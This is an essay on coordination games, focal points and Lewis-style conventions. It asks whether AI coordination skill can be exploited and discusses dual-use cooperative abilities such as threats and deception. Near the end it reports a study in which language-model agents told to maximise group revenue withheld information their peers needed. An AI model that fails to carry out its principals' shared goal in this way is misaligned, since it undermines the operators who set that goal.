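# Coordination skill and the claim that no partner can exploit it

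## Coordination games and the search for safe cooperative abilities

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a coordination game is a situation in which people do well only if their choices fit together. For example, two drivers approaching each other must both keep left or both keep right, and either works. People mostly coordinate by following a convention, a regular practice that each person follows because the others do, or by choosing whatever option stands out, which game theorists call a focal point.

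Some AI researchers want to build systems that cooperate better with people and with one another, but many abilities that help an agent cooperate also help it threaten or deceive. They would like to find abilities that help only with cooperation. Coordination skill looks promising because a partner who wants the same outcome as you has no obvious way to use your skill against you. Whether that reasoning holds depends on the kind of game you are playing.

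### Payoff tables and kinds of game

Game theorists write a simple game as a table. One player chooses a row and the other a column, neither knowing the other's choice, and each cell gives the two payoffs that result, the row player's first. The drivers' game looks like this:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. Left with Left and Right with Right are both Nash equilibria, since a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Of the four outcomes, only the two equilibria are Pareto-optimal.

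The table has a third equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a coin. Against a partner who goes left half the time, going left or right gives the same average payoff of 1/2, so neither driver can gain by always choosing one side. Yet both would do better if they both chose the same side. Equilibrium therefore does not guarantee a good result, even between players who want exactly the same thing. With ten options instead of two, drivers who each rolled a ten-sided die would match only one time in ten.

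If the partner goes left with probability p, going left has an expected payoff of p and going right has an expected payoff of 1 − p. Even a slight reason to think p is above one half is therefore enough to go left. The payoffs give no such reason, because swapping the labels "Left" and "Right" leaves the table unchanged. Two strangers can do better than chance only by using something that isn't in the table.

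This is a pure coordination game, in which the players need only match and every way of matching is equally good for both. It belongs to the larger family of common-interest games, in which whatever raises one player's payoff raises the other's too. If matching on Left paid 2 each, the game would be easier but still one of common interest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, point out that teammates who win a prize together or not at all share an interest in this sense, but two agents who want a prize only one can have do not. Real teammates seldom meet this condition, since each may also care who scores the winning point. AI systems can come closer, because one owner can give several agents precisely the same goal. Two self-driving cars with different owners also come close, because a collision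 would do far more harm than either could gain by squeezing ahead.

Two-player games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are the opposite of common-interest games. Chess and two-player poker are the usual examples, and AI research won many of its best-known victories in such games. A player can prepare for them without knowing the opponent, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. The drivers have no such guarantee, because keeping left is an equilibrium strategy but yields no payoff against someone who has learned to keep right.

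Most games fall between pure common interest and pure conflict, and game theorists call these mixed-motive. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard catalogue of the 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, counting only how each player ranks the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest.

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0 each, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the cooperator with −0.5. Each player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Skill at matching the other player's choice doesn't help, because the problem is the incentive to defect.

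Other mixed-motive games are closer to the drivers' problem. In a mixed-motive coordination game, both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. The simplest case is Battle of the Sexes, where there are two ways to match and each player prefers a different one. In Chicken, each player wants the other to yield, and both lose most if neither does. Players in these games can reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium and still disagree about which one it should be.

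### Cooperative capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues gave the name Cooperative AI to research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. This research takes the agents' preferences as given and looks for ways they can do better together. It differs from the neighbouring field of AI alignment, which aims to give a machine the same goals as its owner. Dafoe and colleagues sort the relevant abilities into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. They count conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, as institutions.

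*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) defines a cooperative capability as a skill that lets agents better achieve the goals they share with others. Examples include spotting a plan that benefits everyone and settling a disagreement over which of two efficient plans to follow.

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, draws this distinction in its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who works there, gives deception as a clear example in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, since a system may be able to deceive but seldom do it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It also describes agents that have well-aligned goals but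 help one another only when they predict that helping will advance those goals. A claim that a capability is safe must hold whatever the intentions of the agent that has it, so these agents, which don't value cooperation for its own sake, are the natural test case.

The wish to advance some capabilities ahead of others comes from an older idea called differential technological development. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that bans on commercially valuable technology rarely hold, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines would be developed before biological weapons. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, add that this requires someone to foresee what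 a technology will do and someone to be able to change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin applied the idea to cooperation in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. They argued that the Foundation should work on skills that reliably raise social welfare and avoid those that could also be dangerous. They added that researchers need a way to measure whether anyone is doing this.

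Mukobi and colleagues tried to build a game that rewards cooperation. They started from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest that only one player can win, so skilled play involves a good deal of betrayal. Their variant ends after a fixed number of years, and each year a player scores the number of supply centres (key territories) it holds minus the number of military units it keeps, so all players can gain at once by disarming. They had language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play both versions. The models took far fewer centres from one another in the new game, and most reached high joint welfare by disarming together. But agents that Mukobi and colleagues designed to exploit the models did so easily. The models are three years old and each condition had only five runs, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still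 useful, and it shows how hard it is to isolate one skill, because a player needs trust, bargaining, threats and coordination all at once, and we can't tell from a good score which of them produced it.

### Why most of these abilities are double-edged

Dafoe and colleagues listed three kinds of downside to their own programme. Cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group, or the public when rivals collude; Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* mentions price-setting, crime rings and coups. Progress on cooperative abilities may also improve coercive ones. Finally, cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, as when a contract holds because a court will punish whoever breaks it, so it may be difficult to train an agent to cooperate without also training it to coerce and compete.

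Researchers call many of these abilities dual-use because of the second and third kinds. Cold War export officials used the term for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, covers the main cases. The ability to make binding promises also lets an agent make binding threats. An agent that can model other minds can anticipate what a partner needs, but can also work out which lie the partner will believe. An agent that can punish others can use that ability to uphold a norm or extort a payment.

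The ability to punish is the one whose good use is easiest to underrate. In a simplified version of their game, Mukobi and colleagues proved that every player does better when everyone disarms early than when everyone disarms late. Early disarmament is sustainable only if the remaining players can jointly punish anyone who rearms, so without the ability to punish, the players lose the better outcome.

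The Foundation extends the point to "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others", and adds that a misaligned system with strong abilities of this kind would be much more dangerous than one without them. It illustrates differential development with seat belts and fast cars, where the number of deaths depends on which spreads first. The Foundation says it is not yet clear what the equivalent of the seat belt would be in Cooperative AI. Its call for proposals includes research into whether and how far the beneficial abilities can be developed separately. In an informal forum post, *Cooperative AI*, one of its employees sees less reason for alarm about the field itself, arguing that others are developing these abilities anyway and the useful job is to steer them.

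Dafoe and colleagues asked whether some capabilities are disproportionately useful for cooperation, as opposed to coercion, and suggested a few candidates. One is skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, because an agent that finds the messages unrewarding can ignore them. Others are trusted mediators, reputation systems and commitments that several parties make together, such as legal contracts, as opposed to unilateral vows. Skill at conventions is not on their list, although conventions appear elsewhere in their paper. Their baseline hypothesis is that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm, but it concerns cooperative abilities as a whole and doesn't help anyone choose among them.

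### The claim about coordination skill

The candidate they passed over is skill at focal points and conventions. The claim is that developers can advance this skill without exposing the agents that have it to exploitation by their partners. A partner exploits a skill by profiting from your having it in a way that leaves you worse off than you would be without it. In a common-interest game, a partner who made you worse off would lose too, so no partner can exploit the skill.

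No published work seems to claim outright that no partner can exploit coordination skill, or to rank cooperative abilities by how dangerous they are. Calling coordination skill the least disputed candidate for a safe ability is an inference from how researchers discuss the others. They have written much more about how commitment, mind-modelling and punishment can go wrong than about how skill at conventions could. This is weak evidence, because the skill may be harmless or few people may have looked for problems. Tilli's list of agent properties includes the ability to identify equilibria and perceive existing norms, alongside coerciveness and deception. Tilli expressly declines to say which properties are desirable, since that depends on what else an agent can do and where it is deployed.

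The closest published idea to the claim is a forecast by Hammond and colleagues. They expect failures between agents with the same goal to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though these failures may still cause trouble in the near term. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse with general progress, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want. This fits the intuition that coordination is the benign part of the subject. It also weakens the case for putting special effort into coordination, if the skill will improve anyway. Dafoe and colleagues still give a reason to want it early. Cooperation builds on existing vocabularies, norms and precedents, and a population of AI systems that settles on a poor convention may have trouble leaving it.

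The Foundation's warning about influence over others is also relevant to the claim, and it requires distinguishing convention-finding from convention-setting. Convention-finding means working out which convention others will follow and matching it, so an agent that does only this adjusts its own behavior without influencing anyone else's. Convention-setting means influencing which convention others will follow, and the warning clearly covers it. The difference hardly matters between two drivers on an open road, because neither loses anything if the other picks the side. But if keeping left leaves one driver with less room than keeping right would, the power to pick is worth something, and the two drivers are no longer playing a common-interest game.

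## What focal points and conventions are, and what skill at them consists of

People solve problems like the two drivers' every day, often with strangers and with no chance to talk first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) tried to explain how in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one of his examples, a husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. They will probably find each other, because each will think of a place so obvious that the other is bound to think of it too.

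Schelling called such a place a focal point, an option that players choose because it stands out to each of them and each expects it to stand out to the others. An option is salient if it stands out from the alternatives, for any reason. Salience to one person isn't enough. The man may love the toy department, but that helps only if his wife would look for him there, and she will look wherever she thinks he expects her to.

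Many things can make an option salient. Schelling's list includes precedent, analogy, symmetry, accidents of arrangement, and who the players are and what they know about each other. He also noticed that an option can stand out by being the only one of its kind. He gave people maps and asked them to meet a partner without communicating. People tended to go to the crossroads when the map had many houses and a single crossroads, and most went to the house when it had many crossroads and a single house. In one trial of the single-house map, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

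### Why the payoffs can't settle the choice

The two equilibria in the drivers' table differ only in name, so the payoffs can't favour either. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the most elaborate attempt to find the right equilibrium by reason alone. Under their theory each driver should choose a side at random, so the two would fail to match half the time. Few researchers still pursue this approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007).

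Schelling argued that rational players should use the names. In his view, players who follow a theory of correct play must do at least as well as people do without it, and people do much better than a coin toss. He compared two versions of a game in which one player names a card from a deck and the other guesses it. If the first player wants the guess to fail, she should pick her card at random, which leaves the guesser one chance in 52. If she wants the guess to succeed, picking at random keeps the chance that low. She needs a card that her partner would think of too, and nobody can calculate which card that is from the rules of the game. How well two people can do this depends on facts about people, so Schelling concluded that this part of game theory is "inherently dependent on empirical evidence".

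### Conventions

A focal point can solve a problem that two people face only once. The philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling's work to explain what happens when the same problem keeps coming back. In Lewis's *Convention* (1969), a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
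3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. If everyone conforms, or everyone but one, then everyone wants the whole population to conform.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would satisfy condition 4 if people followed it instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

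Keeping left in Britain meets these conditions. Drivers do it and expect it of others, few care which side it is, everyone would want any remaining driver to do the same, and keeping right would have worked equally well. Breathing fails condition 5 because a population has no alternative to it. Condition 4 requires more than a Nash equilibrium does. In an equilibrium I don't want to change what I do, but condition 4 also requires that I want you to keep doing what you do.

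Conditions 3 and 4 rule out most cases in which people's interests diverge, so the claim that no partner can exploit coordination skill is partly true by definition if "convention" has Lewis's meaning. Later writers use the word more broadly. The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf drop condition 4, so they can count as a convention the practice that whoever already holds a disputed object keeps it, even though a rival who wants the object would prefer the holder to give way. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the idea that has lasted from Lewis's account is that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups. That idea fits the ordinary sense of the word.

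Lewis's common-knowledge requirement also overstates how much people must understand to have a convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe for religious reasons that their language is the only possible one. Burge argued that their language is still a convention. If he is right, an agent can match a convention without understanding that it is one.

A convention works like a focal point whose salience comes from its history. On Lewis's account, a population first hits on a solution by chance, by agreement or because the solution is salient. Each success sets a precedent, which makes the same solution more salient next time, until everyone expects it. In practice, the two differ in what a newcomer needs. The man in the department store can work out where to go by imagining his wife's thoughts, but a French driver arriving in Britain can't work out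 which side of the road to drive on that way and has to look at what the other cars are doing.

### How often people match

The matching rate is the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. Researchers also call it the coordination index. If N people answer a question and m₁ of them choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, then

matching rate = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)].

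Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner, and 36 said heads. The matching rate is the share of all the ways of drawing one person and then another in which both gave the same answer. Here it is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722, or about 0.75. If they had all tossed coins, it would have been about 0.5.

The same counts give a score for each person. Someone who said heads would match 35 of the other 41 people, or 85%, and someone who said tails would match 5 of them, or 12%. Heads is the better answer only because most of the others said it. In a group that favoured tails as strongly, the same two people would swap scores. Unlike skill at arithmetic, then, a person's skill at focal points can depend on who their partners are.

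Schelling tried several puzzles of this kind:

| Puzzle | Most common answer | Matching rate | Rate if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads (36 of 42) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner (24 of 41) | at least 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Divide $100 between two piles | $50 in each (36 of 41) | at least 0.77 | about 0.01, in whole dollars |
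| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 (12 of 41) | at least 0.08 | close to 0 |

The minimum figures count only matches on the most common answer. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and his respondents' circumstances clearly affected some answers. When asked where in New York they would meet a stranger, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and Schelling thought this might be because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

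More careful experiments support Schelling. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) began a long series of laboratory tests. In one of its games, players saw circles and squares on a grid and had to assign the circles to the squares in the same way as their partner, using only the positions of the shapes. Economists have since replicated and extended these results many times, according to *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020). *Focal Points and Payoff Information* lists seven studies, including Schelling's, in which labels alone helped people match when every option paid the same.

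Even a label with little meaning helps players coordinate. Vincent Crawford and colleagues (2008), whose results Isoni and colleagues report, offered players two options called X and Y that paid $5 to each player if they matched. X attracted 76% of players, for a matching rate of 64%, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. About a third of pairs would still have earned nothing. In these games, every match is equally good for both players. Labels help much less reliably when interests conflict.

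### Two accounts of how people do it

Another of Schelling's puzzles shows how the main explanations work. He wrote that people asked only to pick a positive number choose numbers such as 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When he asked people to write the same number as everyone else, about two-fifths wrote 1, the most common answer.

One explanation is level-k reasoning. It starts from an imagined level-0 player who ignores the partner and picks whatever appeals. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and gives the best response to that. A level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1, and so on, with most people stopping after a step or two. If level-0 players like the number 7 best, a level-1 player will write 7 because it gives the best chance of a match, and players at every higher level will then write 7 too. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player expects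 a mixture of all the lower levels.

The other explanation is team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do. She looks for a rule that would give a good result if both players followed it, then does her part. "Write your favourite number" is a poor rule because favourites differ, but "write the smallest number" always gives the same answer, so she writes 1. Schelling's explanation of the result was similar. He denied that coordinating means guessing what the average person will do.

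The shift from scattered favourites to the number 1 looks like good evidence for team reasoning, but level-k could also explain it. Some naive players do pick 1, and if enough of them do, higher-level players will converge on it. This prediction depends on what one assumes about level-0 players, who are imaginary and can't be observed directly. Team reasoning also has a difficulty, because it departs from the usual assumption that each person chooses the best action given what others will do.

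Michael Bacharach, an economist who helped to turn team reasoning into a formal theory, added that a player's options depend on how she describes the situation to herself. On a map with one house and nine crossroads, someone who sees only ten places can do no better than pick one at random, which gives two such people one chance in ten of meeting. Someone who sees a house and some crossroads has two new options, "go to the house" and "go to a crossroads". The house is the obvious choice, because two players who both choose it are certain to meet, while two who both choose a crossroads have one chance in nine. A surveyor might also notice that one crossroads lies at the map's centre of gravity, but this option is useful only if her partner is likely to notice it too.

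To tell the two accounts apart, experimenters need a game in which the accounts lead to different choices. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) describes one in which two players choose among three unlabelled options. Each gets 10 if they match on the first or second option, 9 if they match on the third, and nothing if they don't match.

Naive players pick one of the two 10s at random, since no labels distinguish them. A level-1 player who expects this gets an average of 5 from either 10 and nothing from the 9, so she also picks a 10. The same holds at every higher level, and two such players match only half the time, for an average of 5 each. A team reasoner compares rules that both players could follow. The rule "pick a 10" is worth 5 on average, because the players can't tell each other which 10 to pick, while "pick the 9" is worth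 9. So she picks the 9, although both players would rather match on a 10, and she would do the same if the unique option were worth only 6.

The evidence is mixed. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) tested the simpler idea that people just give the best response to a partner who chooses at random, and the results didn't fit it. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) used games with two interchangeable options and a third that was best for the team. People were more likely to reason as a team when the third option shared the payoffs more equally than the others did, and less likely when both players would have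 preferred to match on one of the others, as in the game with the 9. The most likely explanation, also given in *Novel evidence of team reasoning*, is that most people can reason in both ways and that details of the game affect which they use.

Two people who each reason sensibly can still fail to coordinate. If a team reasoner meets a level-k reasoner in the game with the 9, they get nothing. Suppose the team reasoner thinks her partner has a probability q of picking a 10. Picking the 9 then earns her 9(1 − q) on average, and picking a 10 earns her 5q. She should stay with the 9 only if q is below 9/14, or about 64%. To do well, she needs to judge how this particular partner thinks, which is a different skill from seeing that the 9 is unique.

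### Four parts of the skill

In *David Lewis on Convention*, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone credit Lewis with the insight that solving coordination problems takes a "distinctive social competence". That competence has at least four parts, and someone may be good at one and poor at another.

The first step is noticing what stands out, which depends more on imagination than on logic. Schelling thought poets might be better at it than logicians. It can also depend on knowledge. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison asked which radio frequency we should search for signals from other civilisations. They proposed 1,420 megacycles, the natural emission frequency of hydrogen, because hydrogen is the most common element and every astronomer anywhere should know the number.

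Cocconi and Morrison also needed a separate ability, predicting what would stand out to their partner. In Schelling's example, ordinary people lost on a circular plain may all walk to its centre. If the plain is irregular, a mathematician might think of its centre of gravity, but she would be foolish to wait there for anyone but another mathematician. People with similar backgrounds can predict each other more easily because each can take her own reaction as a guide to the other's, which doesn't work with an unfamiliar partner.

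An agent that joins an established group needs to learn the existing convention. The simplest model of this is fictitious play, in which a player counts what others have done so far and gives the best response to that record. The drivers' game needs little more. But Sugden points out that any record fits more than one pattern. Suppose a colleague has been at the same café at noon for ten days running, all of them sunny. You might conclude that she goes there at noon every day, or only when it's sunny. On the first wet day, you would look for her there only if you had drawn the first conclusion. To learn the convention, you have to generalise from the past in the way that other people do. This is another coordination problem, and Sugden concludes that people solve it with a shared sense of which patterns stand out. If so, learning by observation can't replace the sense of salience.

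Players who have no convention can form one by playing repeatedly. Two players who choose at random between two options have a 15 in 16 chance of matching at least once in four rounds, and after a match both can simply repeat it. With ten options, the chance falls to about 34%. If both players copy each other after a mismatch, they swap choices and miss again. Schelling gives the example of a dropped phone call, where both people ring back and hear the engaged tone. If each then decides to wait for the other, nobody rings. Players need something that lets them act differently from each other, such as a coin toss or the fact that one of them made the original call.

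Conventions may form without much thought. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has shown that groups can arrive at a shared signalling system when strategies that do better than average become more common, even if no one reasons about other minds and no option is salient. Chance differences at the start then determine which system the group adopts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and colleagues (2018) in which small groups of people behaved much as this model predicts. But research by Robert Hawkins and colleagues (2023) suggests that thinking plays a larger role, since people also develop ways of communicating that are specific to one partner.

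### Finding a convention and setting one

The first three parts of the skill serve convention-finding, while forming a new convention also allows convention-setting. When two players adjust to each other over many rounds, both shape the result, and a player who understands this can try to decide it.

A player who uses fictitious play estimates the partner's behaviour as if her own choices didn't affect it. A more sophisticated player realises that the partner is also learning from her. She can keep choosing the option she wants, accept a few rounds of missed payoffs, and wait for the partner to adapt.

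Someone can also set a convention in a game that people play only once. Schelling describes two players who must pick the same letter from K, G, W, L and R without communicating. One of them proposes R before the umpire reminds them that they may not talk. Schelling argued that they would still settle on R, even if every letter paid the same, because it is now the only letter either has reason to expect from the other. The player who spoke needed no authority, threat or promise, and a notice on the wall would have worked just as well. A department store sign that tells separated couples to meet at the information booth works the same way.

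An agent that is good at finding conventions will reliably follow such a signal, which also makes it easy to steer. Schelling imagined two parachutists who have landed in unfamiliar country and must find each other. One radios that his transmitter works but his receiver doesn't, and that he will stay where he is until the other arrives. She can't bargain with him because he can't hear her, so she has to make the whole journey. He avoids walking, and she is worse off only if she minds the walk. If her radio had been broken, she would have avoided this, but she might never have found him.

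## The argument that no partner can exploit the skill

A parachutist who minds the walk bears a cost that her partner doesn't share. The claim that no partner can exploit coordination skill is about games in which the players have no such difference. The Cooperative AI Foundation has asked researchers for rigorous arguments about which capabilities are desirable, whether in general or under specific conditions. For coordination skill, the argument would go like this:

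1. In a common-interest game, your payoff and your partner's rise and fall together.
2. Coordination skill raises the chance that the two of you match.
3. A self-interested partner therefore never gains by making you worse off.
4. So the skill helps whoever has it and whoever meets them.

The argument is only about the two players, so it offers no assurance to anyone else whom their coordination affects.

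### The proof for identical payoffs

Your partner exploits your skill if having it leaves you worse off than you would be in the same situation without it, given that he can respond to you however he likes in both cases. He can gain more than you without exploiting you. For example, if matching gives you 1 and him 10, and without the skill you would both have got nothing, he hasn't exploited you, because the skill still left you better off.

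Now suppose that the two of you always receive the same payoff. Let V be the average payoff each of you gets when you lack the skill, and W the average payoff when you have it. If the skill leaves you worse off, W is less than V. But V and W are also your partner's averages, so he is worse off too and can't have profited. This is true however clever or dishonest he is. It is also true if his payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of yours.

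For the same reason, both players benefit when only one of them improves. In the experiment with options X and Y, a match paid each player $5, and 76% of people chose X. Suppose your partner is a random member of this group. If you toss a coin, you match half the time and each of you earns $2.50 on average. If you learn that most people pick X and always pick it yourself, you match 76% of the time and each of you earns $3.80 on average. Both of you gain $1.30, although your partner has learned nothing and may not know that you have. If your partner had chosen by tossing a coin, you would have matched half the time whatever you did, so your skill would have neither helped nor hurt either of you.

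### Partners who want something else

Two people can rank every outcome in the same order and still disagree about which risks to take. Suppose you and a colleague earn nothing unless you choose the same project. The safe project pays each of you 1. The risky one has a 40% chance of success, which pays you 2 and your colleague 10, and otherwise pays nothing. You both rank success first, the safe project second and failure last. But the risky project pays you 0.8 on average and your colleague 4, so you prefer the safe project and your colleague prefers the risky one, which makes the choice a game of Battle of the Sexes.

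In this game your partner can exploit you. If you are good at following other people's choices, he can announce the risky project and wait for you to join him. If he knew that you would stick to the safe project whatever he said, he would have to join you there. Your skill lowers your average payoff from 1 to 0.8 and raises his from 1 to 4. The first premise must therefore require that the players' average payoffs rise and fall together across gambles as well as certain outcomes, as identical payoffs always do.

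The argument also doesn't cover a partner who wants to hurt you. In game theory, a player's payoff includes everything he cares about, so a game with a spiteful partner isn't a common-interest game even if both players receive the same money. In the drivers' game, suppose your partner values a match at 1 but subtracts s times whatever you get, so a match is worth 1 − s to him. If s is less than 1, he still wants to match, and his spite does no damage. If s is more than 1, he wants to avoid matching, and your skill makes you predictable. When you reliably choose the obvious side, he can choose the other every time, and you never match. You would match half the time if you tossed a coin.

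You therefore need to know what your partner wants before you can rely on the argument. Giving AI agents the same goal may not settle what they want. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a language model in a group and told them all to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent held information that others needed for their tasks, and lost nothing by sharing it. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always shared.

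The agents might have failed because they didn't know what to ask for. To check this, Yadav and colleagues had software send every request automatically, so the agents only had to decide whether to answer. Groups of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini still completed less than 20% of the possible total. When software answered the requests, the same models passed 90%, so they could do the work but didn't share what they knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily and passed 90% when software made the requests. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the experiment shows that agents with the same instructions may not act as if they had the same payoffs.

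### Reasoning further than your partner

The second premise is true by definition if "coordination skill" just means success at matching, but it is less obvious if the term means being good at reasoning about what a partner will do.

One simple argument that more reasoning can't hurt is that someone who can think five steps ahead can also think one step ahead, so she can stop wherever her partner stops. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) builds a model on this idea. Each player reasons step by step until more thought no longer seems worth the effort. A player who believes her partner stopped earlier then plays the best response to the point where he stopped.

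But she has to judge that point correctly. Suppose that 40% of people asked to write the same number as a partner just write 7 because they like it, and 5% write 1 for the same reason. Two such people match at least 16% of the time. A player who decides that 1 is the best rule for a team, and wrongly expects her partner to reason the same way, matches only 5% of the time. She would do best to write 7, which matches 40% of the time. Her partner loses as much as she does, so he hasn't exploited her, but her extra reasoning has made them both worse off. The evidence on language models doesn't show a reliable benefit from more reasoning either. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that it didn't improve matching and sometimes reduced it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found mixed effects in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

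### Who pays for adapting

If the player who reasons further adapts to her partner, she loses nothing when every match is equally good, but in Battle of the Sexes she can lose the outcome she prefers. Alaoui and colleagues gave people a test of strategic sophistication, labelled them according to their scores, and had the highest and lowest scorers play against each other and among themselves. A match on a player's favourite paid that player 51 or 70, depending on the version, and the partner 50.

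High scorers gave way more often to low scorers than to one another, while low scorers played much the same against everyone. Pairs with different labels coordinated more often than pairs with the same label, and the extra matches were on the option the low scorer preferred. Being thought sophisticated was therefore a disadvantage, although a player who gave way still got 50 and might have got nothing by holding out. The disadvantage also depended on the payoffs. In a version with a penalty for one kind of mismatch, the model predicted that high scorers would give way less, and the results fitted that prediction.

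Acquiring the skill can also take a lot of effort. In *Linguistic Justice*, the philosopher Van Parijs (2002) considers cases in which one group learns another's language but not the reverse. Both groups benefit from being able to talk, but only one has made the effort. He argues that this is unjust unless the groups share the burden, and in *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride* he proposes that each should contribute in proportion to its benefit.

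Suppose a common language is worth 5 to each of two people and learning the other's language costs 3. The learner ends up with 2 and the native speaker with 5. If they would otherwise have no common language, the learner is still better off for having learned, so the native speaker hasn't exploited her ability to learn. Under Van Parijs's rule, each would bear 1.5 of the cost and end up with 3.5.

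But suppose he would have learned her language if she had been unable to learn his. Then he would have had 2 and she would have had 5, so her ability leaves her 3 worse off and him 3 better off. They are playing Chicken, because each wants the other to do the learning and both do worst if neither does. A game that looks like pure coordination once everyone speaks the language may not have been one while someone still had to learn it.

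### Good followers of a bad convention

Even when payoffs are identical, improving everyone's skill can leave a group worse off. Economists call the simplest case a Hi-Lo game:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, but both players earn more by matching on High. If you expect a fraction q of the people you meet to choose High, High earns you 2q on average and Low earns you 1 − q. High is the better choice only if q is more than one third.

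In a group whose convention is Low, members who know the convention follow it, and those who don't choose High because it has the higher payoff. If 40% don't know the convention, High earns 0.8 on average and Low earns 0.6. The followers then have a reason to switch, and each switch raises High's average further, until everyone chooses High and gets 2. If training in convention-finding had first cut the uninformed share to 20%, High would earn only 0.4 and Low 0.8. The followers would keep choosing Low, the rest would join them, and everyone would get 1.

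In the trained group, each person who learns the convention benefits because she matches more of the people she meets, and those who already follow it benefit too. No one exploits anyone, because no one profits from being stuck. Yet everyone would have done better if fewer of them had been good at finding the convention. The fourth step of the argument is true of each person's skill when the others' behaviour is held fixed, but it can be false when the group improves together.

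Dafoe and colleagues point out that moving to a better equilibrium takes more understanding than staying in the current one. People can see from experience that their equilibrium works, but to leave it they have to imagine an alternative or find one by chance.

Communication can help. If I tell you that I will choose High and you believe me, you will choose High, which gives me a reason to do what I said. One sentence may be enough for two people, but in a large group the speaker has to convince people that more than a third of those they meet will switch at about the same time. An agent that can only find conventions can't do this, so the group needs someone who can set them.

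### Skills you can ignore

Dafoe and colleagues' argument for cheap talk is that an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. This would work even between people with opposed interests, since a listener is free to stop listening. The argument resembles a familiar result about decisions made by one person. In *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) note that a lone decision maker can never be worse off for having more information, because she can always disregard it.

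The result doesn't carry over to games in general, as they show with an example from Bassan and colleagues. A card is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses the colour aloud, then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names whichever colour the first didn't, and each earns $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and earn $2 each.

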